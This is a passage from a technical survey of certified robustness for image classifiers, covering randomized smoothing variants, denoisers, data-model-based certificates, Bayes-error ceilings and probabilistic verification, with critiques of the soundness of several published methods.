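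The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at five radii. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that gives a certificate.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for all images | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for all images | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
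| Dual smoothing, same classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |

After fine-tuning, dual smoothing certifies more images than Multiscale at every radius in the table except zero. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at every tested radius up to 1.25, without any fine-tuning. Dual smoothing is most useful when one system must certify inputs at both small and large radii. If only one radius matters, a fixed σ suited to that radius is simpler and usually better.

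In principle, choosing the best σ for each image should beat any fixed level. Part of the loss must come from the estimator, which works with noise of σₑ = 1.0. At that noise level, the image classifier itself gets fewer than half the images right. A wrong choice of σ reduces R_c, and a divided vote reduces R_σ.

Certification took 22.6 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ and an average of 20.2 for Multiscale. Training takes much more compute on large datasets. Measuring the best σ for the training images took 6 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 but about 5,400 on ImageNet, even with only 100 noisy copies per measurement.

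The proof also holds when each σ has its own classifier. The estimator can then send each image to a network specialised for the chosen noise level. Replacing one of these networks with a better one requires retraining only the estimator.

### Using a neighbour's certificate

In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) keep σ fixed and look for a larger certified ball around a nearby point. If a point 0.2 away from the image has a certified radius of 0.8, its ball contains every point within 0.6 of the image. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they report larger radii for more than 80% of images, with an average gain of 5%.

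However, a single neighbour cannot provide a real gain. The proof of dual smoothing uses the fact that σ · Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most the distance moved. With exact probabilities, a point 0.2 away can therefore have a radius at most 0.2 larger, and subtracting the distance cancels the gain. Any improvement from this step must come from sampling error, and Cullen and colleagues used only 1,000 samples per point on Tiny-ImageNet. They also combine several balls and use the limits on pixel values, which can give real gains. In either case, a certifier should confirm the chosen points with fresh samples, because a search over many noisy estimates tends to select those that are too high.

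### Put a denoiser in front of the classifier

A well-chosen σ helps little if the base network cannot classify noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without noise, using σ = 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 41.4% of images with the noise-trained network and 0.8% with the network trained without noise.

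Denoised smoothing works with a classifier trained only on clean images. For every noisy copy, a denoiser first estimates the clean image, and the classifier then labels the estimate. The denoiser brings knowledge of the input distribution into the method, because it has learned from many images what clean ones look like. Salman introduced the approach in 2020 with different co-authors. In 2023, Carlini and co-authors used a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise at many levels, so the same model can be used for every σ, and it needs only one denoising step per copy.

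The certificate is valid even if the denoiser is poor. Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, state the smoothing theorem for any base classifier, including one with random outputs. The denoiser and classifier together are one such classifier, and the certifier measures p for the pair. If the denoiser makes a cat look like a dog in 40% of the noisy copies, p falls to 0.60 and the radius to 0.25σ. If it does this in 60% of the copies, the system certifies the wrong label, but the prediction is still stable within the radius.

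The certificate also holds for images unlike those in the denoiser's training set, though the certified radii may be smaller. However, the system must add the noise to the received image before denoising it. If it denoised the image first, the certificate would cover only changes to the denoised image, and the denoiser might amplify a small attack into a much larger change.

The first two rows of ImageNet results below come from Alfarra and colleagues and show the best result across several noise levels at each radius. The other rows come from Sun and colleagues.

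| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noise (2019) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 37.4% | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Network trained on attacks and noise (2019) | 60.8% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 35.6% | 25.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 (2023) | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 (2023) | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale with a fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
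| Dual smoothing with a denoiser and fine-tuned classifier (2026) | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Diffusion denoising greatly improved certified accuracy at radii up to 1. At 1.5 and 2, the 2019 network trained on adversarial examples still does slightly better. With more noise, less of the image can be recovered, and the denoiser may fill in details from another class.

Some of the gain comes from a larger classifier. The 2019 results use ResNet-50, while the later ones use a classifier with 305 million parameters, more than ten times as many. The denoiser adds a lot of computation, since every noisy copy has to pass through it and the ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters.

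### Reduce the sampling

If every noisy copy of an image gets the same label, 100 copies already certify a radius of 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000. If a radius of σ is enough, certification can therefore stop early on easy images.

An ordinary confidence limit is valid only for a number of samples fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment raises the chance of a false certificate. A confidence sequence is a series of limits that all hold at once with the stated probability, so the certifier may stop at any time. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 method by Voráček based on this idea reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 40.9%, compared with 41.4% for ordinary sampling. On ImageNet, the time fell from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds. The guarantee is unchanged because the method still takes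 votes from the actual network.

Sampling also slows down training when the aim is to enlarge the certified radius. Zhen and colleagues replace it with a calculation that carries the mean and covariance of the noise through the network, layer by layer. If the final scores are roughly Gaussian, p is approximately

Φ((mean lead of the top class) / (standard deviation of that lead)).

Convolutional structure makes this computationally practical. Every position uses the same weights, so one covariance matrix over the channels can represent all positions in a layer. This is exact only without activation functions, so it is an approximation for real networks. It made training about 5 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times faster on ImageNet, with a small loss of accuracy. The approximation is acceptable in training because an error there can make the network less robust but cannot make a later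 certificate false, provided that certificate comes from proper sampling.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing is not sound

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, or LBS, uses an approximation in the certificate itself. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a calculation based on one pass through the network and its gradients:

1. They approximate all but the last layer by a linear function around the image.
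2. They use this function to estimate a Gaussian distribution of class scores under the noise, adding some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. They replace the Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of class probabilities and is easy to sample from.
4. They draw 100,000 such lists, count how often the predicted class comes first, and put a lower confidence limit on that share into the usual radius formula.

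LBS takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

Lin and colleagues' confidence limit applies to the wrong probability, although they call the certificate statistically sound. It bounds how often the predicted class ranks first in draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but the smoothing theorem requires a bound on how often the network gives that class to noisy copies of the image. Taking more draws makes the estimate of the first probability more precise but does not bring it closer to the second.

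These probabilities differ because of two approximations. The first, a linear function, is accurate only for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28 on a CIFAR-10 image, half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. The paper does not bound this error. For the second approximation, it bounds the difference between the Gaussian and Dirichlet distributions when the scores vary little, but the bound contains an unknown constant. The method never subtracts an error term from p.

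The error can be large, even in the paper's own results. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, LBS gives a certified accuracy of 81.1% at a radius of 0.5, while ordinary sampling gives 0.8%. A radius of 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.84. With 100,000 noisy copies, the sampled limit is normally within half a percentage point of the true p, so sampling would have certified nearly all of the images LBS certified if their p were that high. Most of the LBS certificates therefore use a value of p that is higher than the network's true value.

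Treating LBS's own output as the classifier doesn't solve the problem, because the smoothing theorem covers the average of one fixed function over Gaussian noise. LBS builds a new linear approximation for each image, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the approximation.

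## Build the classifier around the shape of the data

One can build the classifier from a model of the data instead of putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. If the data model is simple enough, the best classifier and its certificate can both be written in closed form.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose two equally common classes each follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their centres lie on opposite sides of a plane, each at distance 2 from it, and the classifier predicts the class whose side the input is on. The certified radius is the input's distance from the plane. An input falls on the correct side with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%. It falls on the correct side and at least 1 away from the plane with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, which is the certified accuracy at radius 1.

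No classifier can do better at that radius. An attacker can move every input by 1 towards the plane, leaving two Gaussians centred only 1 away from it. No classifier can tell these apart with more than 84.1% accuracy.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the general formula. If the centres lie at distance a from the plane and the standard deviation is s, the best robust accuracy is Φ((a − r)/s) when the radius r is less than a. At larger radii it is 50%, which a classifier can achieve by always giving the same answer. The plane does worse at radius 3, where only 15.9% of inputs are correctly classified and certified.

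*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that a plane is also optimal when one class is more common. The proof uses the fact that, of all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when it grows by a fixed distance.

The best robust classifier is still linear when the spread differs between directions but is the same for both classes, according to *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021). However, it may be a very different plane from the best one for clean inputs. Suppose the centres are (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), with standard deviations of 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The best clean classifier relies mostly on the second feature, which varies less, and is almost 100% accurate. But an attacker with r = 1 can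 flip the sign of that feature and make nearly every prediction wrong. A plane that relies mainly on the first feature has a robust accuracy of 87.1%.

In practice, the centres and spreads must be estimated from data. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, proved that learning from n samples in d dimensions adds an unavoidable robust error proportional to d/n. This error shrinks quickly as the classes move further apart relative to their spread and the size of the attack.

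An error in the Gaussian model cannot invalidate a certificate here, because the distance from an input to the plane does not depend on the distribution the input came from. If the model is wrong, the plane may be badly placed and the certified accuracy may be lower than expected.

### Robust classes must concentrate on a small volume

Real images do not follow two Gaussians, so it helps to know which distributions allow a robust classifier at all. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved a necessary condition for Euclidean attacks. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and assume that the data stay away from its edge. A class is concentrated if some set S contains at least a share 1 − δ of its inputs and has a volume of at most

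C · e^(−nε),

where C is a constant. If a classifier has an error of at most δ under attacks of length ε, at least one class must be concentrated in this sense. If the K classes are equally common, all of them must be, with Kδ in place of δ.

The proof has three steps:

1. Let A be the region where the classifier predicts a given class, and let A′ be the part of A that lies at least ε from its boundary.
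2. Every input of this class that the classifier gets right under all attacks lies in A′. For at least one class, A′ therefore contains a share of at least 1 − δ.
3. Growing A′ by ε in every direction gives a region that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits how slowly a volume can grow in this way, and implies that the volume of A′ is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times that of A.

For images with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the last factor is 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a 784-dimensional ball by a tenth multiplies its volume by the same factor, so a class spread evenly over the smaller ball would meet the condition.

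The theorem helps explain why robust classifiers can exist despite earlier impossibility results. One of those results implies that any classifier is vulnerable on most inputs of a class, provided the class's probability density has no very high peaks. A concentrated class can have such peaks, and the lower bound on the fraction of vulnerable inputs then becomes negative, so it no longer rules out a robust classifier.

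Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could concentrate on the same set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, which allows at most a share γ of each class to lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Together, the two conditions guarantee that a classifier exists with a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier predicts a class everywhere within ε of that class's set, except at points also within ε of another class's set.

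For example, suppose two classes fill thin slabs that cross at right angles inside a cube with sides of length 2. The robust error is at most 2ε plus half the slabs' thickness. With a thickness of 0.02 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 11%. The errors come from inputs near the crossing.

The theorem does not provide a way to find the sets. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images probably satisfy both conditions, because a small change to an image of a cat rarely makes it look like a dog to a person. But the set of all cat images may be so complicated that a good description of it is computationally hard to find.

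### Polyhedral certificates for data near subspaces

If each class lies near a low-dimensional linear subspace, the training images themselves can describe the sets. Pal and colleagues classify an image x by approximating it with a combination of a few training images and looking at their labels. The equivalent dual calculation is easier to certify:

1. Form the polytope K of all vectors d whose dot product with every training image lies between −1 and 1.
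2. Multiply x by a constant λ and find the nearest point to λx in K.
3. Identify the training images whose limits this point touches, and predict their most common label.

All points that project onto the same face of K touch the same limits, so they get the same prediction. These points form a polyhedron, which is the certified region.

With λ = 2 and two training images, (1, 0) from class A and (0, 1) from class B, K is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). For x = (1, 0.2), the scaled point (2, 0.4) projects to (1, 0.4), which touches only the limit set by the first image, so the prediction is A. The certified region contains every point with x₁ at least 0.5 and x₂ strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. The region is unbounded because x₁ can increase without limit, but an attacker can leave it by raising x₂ by 0.3. The largest Euclidean ball around x that fits inside the region therefore has a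 radius of only 0.3.

This certificate also holds for any input, even if the data do not lie near subspaces. In that case, the nearby training images may have the wrong labels, which lowers accuracy.

On images of handwritten digits scaled to length 1, the classifier used 10,000 training images and was about 97% accurate. Pal and colleagues then attacked a randomized-smoothing classifier with changes that stayed inside the polyhedra. When the changes reached a length of about 0.4, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, while the polyhedral certificates still held. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy had fallen below 10% at a radius of about 0.06, but the test used only 100 noisy copies for each certificate and no tuning.

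That comparison favours the polyhedral method, because it allows only changes that the method has certified. An attacker limited only by the length of the change would choose a direction where the polyhedron is narrow. Finding the exact Euclidean radius requires a constraint for every corner of the face, and there can be far too many corners. Pal and colleagues therefore applied randomized smoothing to their classifier to get Euclidean certificates.

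Computing a polyhedral certificate took 11.7 seconds per digit on one processor. The CIFAR-10 tests used only features from pretrained networks, so those certificates do not cover changes to the pixels.

### Boxes against attacks on a few pixels

Some attackers change only a few pixels, but can set them to any value and choose them anywhere in the image. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, extended the theory to these attacks, renaming concentration "localization". If a classifier withstands changes to k of n pixels with an error of at most δ, some class must have a share of at least 1 − δ in a set of volume at most

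C · e^(−k²/n).

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the whole space has volume 1. For an attack on 13 of the 784 pixels, the exponential factor is 0.81 and C is at least 1, so the condition excludes almost nothing. It becomes strict only for much larger attacks, such as one on 100 pixels, where the factor is about 3 in a million.

The sufficient condition also holds for any other measure of distance, including the number of changed pixels, and it suggests a simple classifier called Box-NN. Box-NN represents each class by a set of boxes, and each box sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits, and the image gets the label of the nearest box.

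Changing one pixel changes the distance to any box by at most 1. So if the nearest box is at distance d₁ and the nearest box with a different label is at distance d₂, the prediction is safe against changes to fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels. If the distances are 10 and 37, the certificate covers 13 pixels. The certificate is deterministic and takes very little computation. Methods that vote over random subsets of pixels run the classifier many times, and in these tests their certificates had an error probability of 5%.

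Pal and colleagues compared the methods by the largest number of altered pixels at which at least half the test images were still correctly classified and certified. On handwritten digits, Box-NN reached 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method, which votes over fixed groups of pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it reached 22, compared with 16 for a random-subset method. Box-NN certified fewer images than some earlier methods when the attack altered very few pixels.

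Learning the boxes is the main difficulty. Training starts with boxes around randomly chosen training images and adjusts their limits by gradient descent. A count of pixels has no useful gradient, so this requires several approximations. Pal and colleagues say that learning the boxes becomes harder on more complicated datasets, and they tested only the two simple ones. Shifting a photograph slightly can move many pixels outside their limits, so a varied class may need a very large number of boxes.

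### Gaussian mixtures in the features of a pretrained encoder

A pretrained encoder may turn complicated images into features with a simpler distribution. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) fit one Gaussian to each class's features. They then classify images by quadratic discriminant analysis, which scores each class by combining the distance of the image's features from the class's centre, measured relative to the class's spread, with the size of that spread and how common the class is.

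Let m be the lead of the top class over the runner-up at the feature vector z. Moving z by a distance t can reduce the lead over any rival by at most 2ct + wt². Here c measures how steeply the scores diverge at z, and w, which is zero or positive, measures how much faster the lead can fall further away because the classes have different spreads. The lead stays positive as long as t is less than

m / (√(c² + wm) + c).

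In the example with two Gaussians, an input at distance 3 from the plane has m = 24, c = 4 and w = 0. The formula gives a radius of 24/8 = 3, the exact distance.

Converting this into a certificate for pixels requires an upper bound L on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. If the feature radius is 3 and L = 6, the pixel radius is 0.5, provided the bound holds throughout that ball. The theorem as printed multiplies only the square root by L, which would give 24/28 = 0.86 here. An implementation should instead divide the whole feature radius by L.

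The fitted mixture will not match the real features exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If it is at most κ, certified accuracy on the real features is at most √(κ/2) lower than on the fitted mixture. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows a loss of 100, which makes the bound useless. If the features were independent, their divergences would add up, so a divergence of 0.001 in each of the 128 features used here would allow a loss of 25 points.

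If the KL condition fails, the individual certificates still hold, because the formula for the radius depends on the fitted classifier and not on the true distribution. But certified accuracy can no longer be predicted from the mixture alone, so it should be measured on labelled test images. The proof of the KL bound also leaves out the labels, so it only limits how much the share of certified inputs can fall, whether or not those inputs are classified correctly. To cover correctness as well, the condition must apply to features and labels jointly.

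Emmanouilidis and colleagues report no KL divergence values. They applied a standard test for Gaussian distributions, based on asymmetry and tail weight, and every class passed. But passing the test does not put an upper limit on the divergence.

A more serious problem is the estimate of L. The paper uses CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image and extrapolates to the largest one. The result can be too small, so the reported accuracies are estimates of what a valid certificate might achieve. The table compares these accuracies with the best earlier figure at each radius in the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, which does not include diffusion denoising.

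| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with Gaussian mixture | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Best earlier figure in the comparison | 86.2% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

The large gain at 0.5 would need a proven L before anyone could rely on it. On ImageNet, the method did less well than DensePure, a smoothing method based on a diffusion model, but took much less time:

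| ImageNet | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 |
| Encoder with Gaussian mixture | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 |

Ordinary randomized smoothing took 3.0 minutes in the same test, so replacing a sound certificate with an estimated one saved only about a tenth of the time.

The method is more reliable when the inputs themselves follow a Gaussian mixture, because it then needs no encoder and no L. In tests with up to ten such classes, its certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under actual attacks and higher than the guarantee from the earlier concentration theorem.

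### Does class overlap cap certified accuracy?

Even a perfect model of the data cannot remove overlap between classes. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on clean inputs, is above zero whenever the same image could belong to more than one class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) notes that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10.

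They argue that requiring robustness increases the overlap between classes, because each input has to share its label with everything in its perturbation set. This is like spreading every class out by the size of the attack. They prove that this spreading can never reduce the Bayes error. On Chan, an artificial dataset with two classes, it raised the Bayes error from 5.4% to 9.7%.

They calculate an upper limit on certified accuracy from the spread-out classes. They count every point within the attack radius of the best class boundary as an error, then add the remaining overlap between the classes elsewhere. Moons, in the table below, is another artificial two-class dataset.

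| Dataset | Maximum change | Bayes error | Calculated ceiling | Certified accuracy achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 8.5% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Chan | 0.15 | 5.4% | 34.2% | 32.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 3.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.2% | 67.5% | 62.8% |

The calculated ceiling is not a valid upper bound. For the two Gaussian classes in one dimension, with an attack radius of 1, Zhang and Sun's formula gives a ceiling of 80.5%, but the classifier that splits the line at the midpoint has a certified accuracy of 84.1%. The formula effectively counts the attack twice, first by spreading the inputs and then by excluding those near the boundary. Certified accuracy depends on the original inputs, so only the second step belongs in the calculation.

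The image figures are also weak because they depend on estimates of probability density in 784 or 3,072 dimensions, where data are extremely sparse. They also conflict with the Gaussian-mixture result. On CIFAR-10, a maximum change of 2/255 fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.435, so a certified accuracy of 78.2% at radius 0.5 would exceed the ceiling of 67.5%. Neither figure has a valid proof, so the conflict doesn't show which is wrong. Exact verification has already proven 66.0% for one network in the 2026 verification competition's results, which is close to the ceiling.

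Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so it is at most 100% minus the Bayes error, or about 95% on CIFAR-10 if the estimate is right. A tighter limit requires an argument like the one for two Gaussians, in which an attacker moves the classes closer together. That calculation is exact when the distribution is known, but we don't know the distribution of photographs.

### Modelling patches instead of whole images

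A convolutional network with small receptive fields only needs a model of small patches, which should be much easier to learn. A 17-by-17-pixel colour patch has 867 values, about 174 times fewer than a 224-by-224 image. With a stride of 8, each such image also provides 676 overlapping patches to learn from.

A brief literature search found no certificate that combines limited receptive fields with a model of the distribution of natural patches. The nearest results were BagCert and PatchGuard, which don't use such a model. For future work, Metzen and Yatsura suggest learnable receptive fields, self-attention and other ways of combining the local scores.

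Existing methods could be combined. Suppose a Gaussian-mixture classifier gives each patch one vote, and each vote has a certified Euclidean radius of 0.5 within its patch. Changing a vote then requires a perturbation with a squared length of at least 0.25 in that patch. With 17-pixel patches and a stride of 8, each pixel lies in at most nine patches. A perturbation of length 1 to the whole image therefore has a squared length of at most 9 when summed over the patches, so it can change at most 36 votes. Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so a lead of more than 72 votes certifies the prediction at radius 1. This holds even if the patches are not independent or the mixture is inaccurate.

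The likely obstacle is class overlap. A patch of grass can appear in photographs of dogs, horses and footballs, so the classes' patch distributions overlap far more than their whole-image distributions. Many votes would be wrong or have very small radii. Larger patches would separate the classes better, but their distribution would be harder to model, and each pixel would lie in more patches.

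## Settle for a guarantee that holds with stated probability

A guarantee that has a small, stated probability of failing can cover larger disturbances, or require only a few dozen network runs instead of thousands. It may suit someone concerned only with sensor noise, or the operator of a large image archive who can tolerate a few wrong approvals per hundred images.

### PROVEN: random noise on one image

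PROVEN, the noise method of Weng and colleagues, takes its linear bound from Fast-Lin, CROWN or CNN-Cert. For one rival class, the bound on the predicted class's lead g holds whenever no pixel of the image x₀ changes by more than ε:

g(x) ≥ a·x + c.

The probability that the predicted class stays ahead is therefore at least the probability that a·x + c is positive, which is easier to bound because a·x is only a weighted sum of random pixel values.

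Let μ = a·x₀ + c be the value of the bound at the clean image. An attacker can lower it by up to ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case certificate requires

ε < μ / ‖a‖₁.

Random disturbances partly cancel each other. If they are independent, symmetric around zero and no larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their weighted sum is likely to stray:

failure probability ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖²)),

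where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted failure probability η gives

ε = μ / (‖a‖ · √(2 ln(1/η))).

Suppose a 28-by-28 image of a digit has independent uniform noise on all 784 pixels, every weight is 1, and μ = 7.84. The worst-case certificate allows each pixel to change by up to 7.84/784 = 0.01. Here ‖a‖ is 28, and the square root is 4.29 for η = 0.0001, so PROVEN allows noise of up to 7.84/(28 × 4.29) = 0.065 on each pixel, about 6.5 times as much.

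Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the noise. The sum of 784 uniform disturbances is very nearly Gaussian, and using that fact would raise the factor from 6.5 to about 13. However, a ten-class network has nine rival classes, and dividing the failure probability equally among them lowers the Hoeffding factor from 6.5 to 5.9.

The gain also depends on how the weights are spread, because it comes from changes to different pixels cancelling each other out. With η = 0.0001 and equal weights, the formula beats the worst-case certificate only if the lead depends on at least 19 pixels.

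These guarantees don't cover an attacker who chooses the change. In the example, an attacker can make the linear bound negative by lowering every pixel by slightly more than 0.01, whereas random noise lowers all 784 pixels at once with a probability of about 10⁻²³⁶. Even someone who can only add random noise may succeed by trying often enough. A failure probability of 0.0001 per attempt allows a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts.

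Weng and colleagues ran such an attack on 100 test images, using up to 300,000 noisy samples. Uniform noise of up to 0.25 eventually changed 25% of the predictions of a two-layer convolutional network that classifies digits. Noise that moved each pixel by the full 0.25 in a random direction changed 72%.

### Why PROVEN's measured gains are smaller

The factor of 6.5 assumes that a and c stay fixed as ε grows. In a real network, more noise leaves more units undecided and loosens the relaxation, so μ shrinks. Once μ reaches zero, the formula gives no guarantee. Real weights are also unequal, which reduces the benefit of cancellation.

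The table shows the largest noise that PROVEN certified at 99.99% confidence and at 5% confidence, averaged over 10 images for the fully connected networks and 100 for the convolutional ones. Pixel values span a range of 1.

| Network | Worst case | 99.99% confidence | Gain at 99.99% | 5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 1.76 times | 0.0582 |
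| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 1.34 times | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 ReLUs | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 1.16 times | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 1.11 times | 0.00210 |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.0457 | 0.0637 | 1.39 times | 0.0718 |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.0375 | 0.1311 | 3.50 times | 0.2303 |
| CIFAR-10, 5-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.00402 | 0.00465 | 1.16 times | 0.00473 |
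| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.0725 | 0.0737 | 1.02 times | 0.0737 |

The last column shows how much of the limit comes from the relaxation. With a fixed linear bound, lowering the required confidence from 99.99% to 5% would allow 13 times as much noise. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 units per layer, the same change allowed only 0.4% more noise, so the linear bound must have become useless at almost exactly that noise level.

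Weng and colleagues suggest that PROVEN's gains shrink with depth because the linear bounds become looser and the variance increases. Consistent with the first reason, PROVEN's gain over the worst case on the four-layer digit network rose from 2.1% with Fast-Lin's bounds to 33.9% with CROWN's tighter ones.

The paper says the experiment limits the noise to the worst-case size, but the ordinary certificate already covers all such noise with certainty. The results make sense only if the noise can be as large as the ε in the table, as the formula assumes.

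PROVEN's results for Gaussian noise are approximations. A weighted sum of Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, so the failure probability of the linear bound is easy to compute. But the linear bound holds only if every pixel's noise stays within ε, and Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large. Weng and colleagues choose the noise level so that each pixel stays within ε 99.7% of the time. With 784 independent pixels, all of them stay within ε only 12% of the time. A sound version would add the probability that any pixel leaves this range to the failure probability. Keeping that added probability below 0.0001 would require ε to be about 5.3 standard deviations instead of 3.

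### Bounds that tighten with more computation

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can improve its bounds by running for longer, which PROVEN cannot do with its linear bound. The method bounds the probability that the output is at most y, for every y. If the output is the lead over a rival, the probability at y = 0 is the probability of failure.

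A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes and is linear on each one. Within each polytope, the method integrates the noise's probability density over the part where the output is at most y. The result is exact if the density is piecewise polynomial. For other densities, and for activations such as tanh, the method bounds the true functions above and below with simpler ones. Using more pieces brings the upper and lower bounds on the probability as close together as desired.

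In one test, a network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units predicted the progress of diabetes from patient data, with noise on one input. The upper and lower bounds differed by 0.013 on average. On average, an estimate from 100 million random samples fell outside the bounds at 7 of the 20 values of y, so sampling was less accurate than the bounds there.

The tests used at most three random inputs because the number of polytopes can grow as w^(nL), where w is the layer width, n is the number of inputs and L is the number of layers. For three inputs and three layers of 32 units, that is 32⁹, or about 35 trillion. The actual number is usually far smaller, but the method still can't handle an image with hundreds of noisy pixels.

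Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, handle somewhat larger networks by dividing the inputs into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. The probability that Gaussian noise lands in a box is easy to compute. The method repeats three steps:

1. It takes the undecided box with the highest probability and samples points in it, favouring those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.
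2. It fits a regression tree to the samples. The tree splits the box into smaller ones, which tend to follow that boundary.
3. It runs CROWN on each new box to try to prove that all its outputs are safe, or that all are unsafe. The remaining boxes stay undecided.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the true probability of safety. Subtracting the total for the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound.

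The largest networks in the tests had five inputs and six layers of 50 units, and came from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. For one of them, the method placed the probability of safety between 98.5% and 100% in 47 seconds. An earlier tool, ProbStar, took 316 seconds and gave a range 6.3 percentage points wide. Across nine of these networks, the new method gave ranges between 1.5 and 7.6 points wide.

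More inputs made the problem much harder. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs and five layers of only 20 units, the ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Sampled tightening of linear relaxations

Sampling can instead tighten the relaxation itself by narrowing its limits on the hidden units. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which runs the network on random points in the perturbation set and uses the smallest and largest values at each unit as that unit's limits. An existing method such as CROWN then computes output bounds from these narrower limits.

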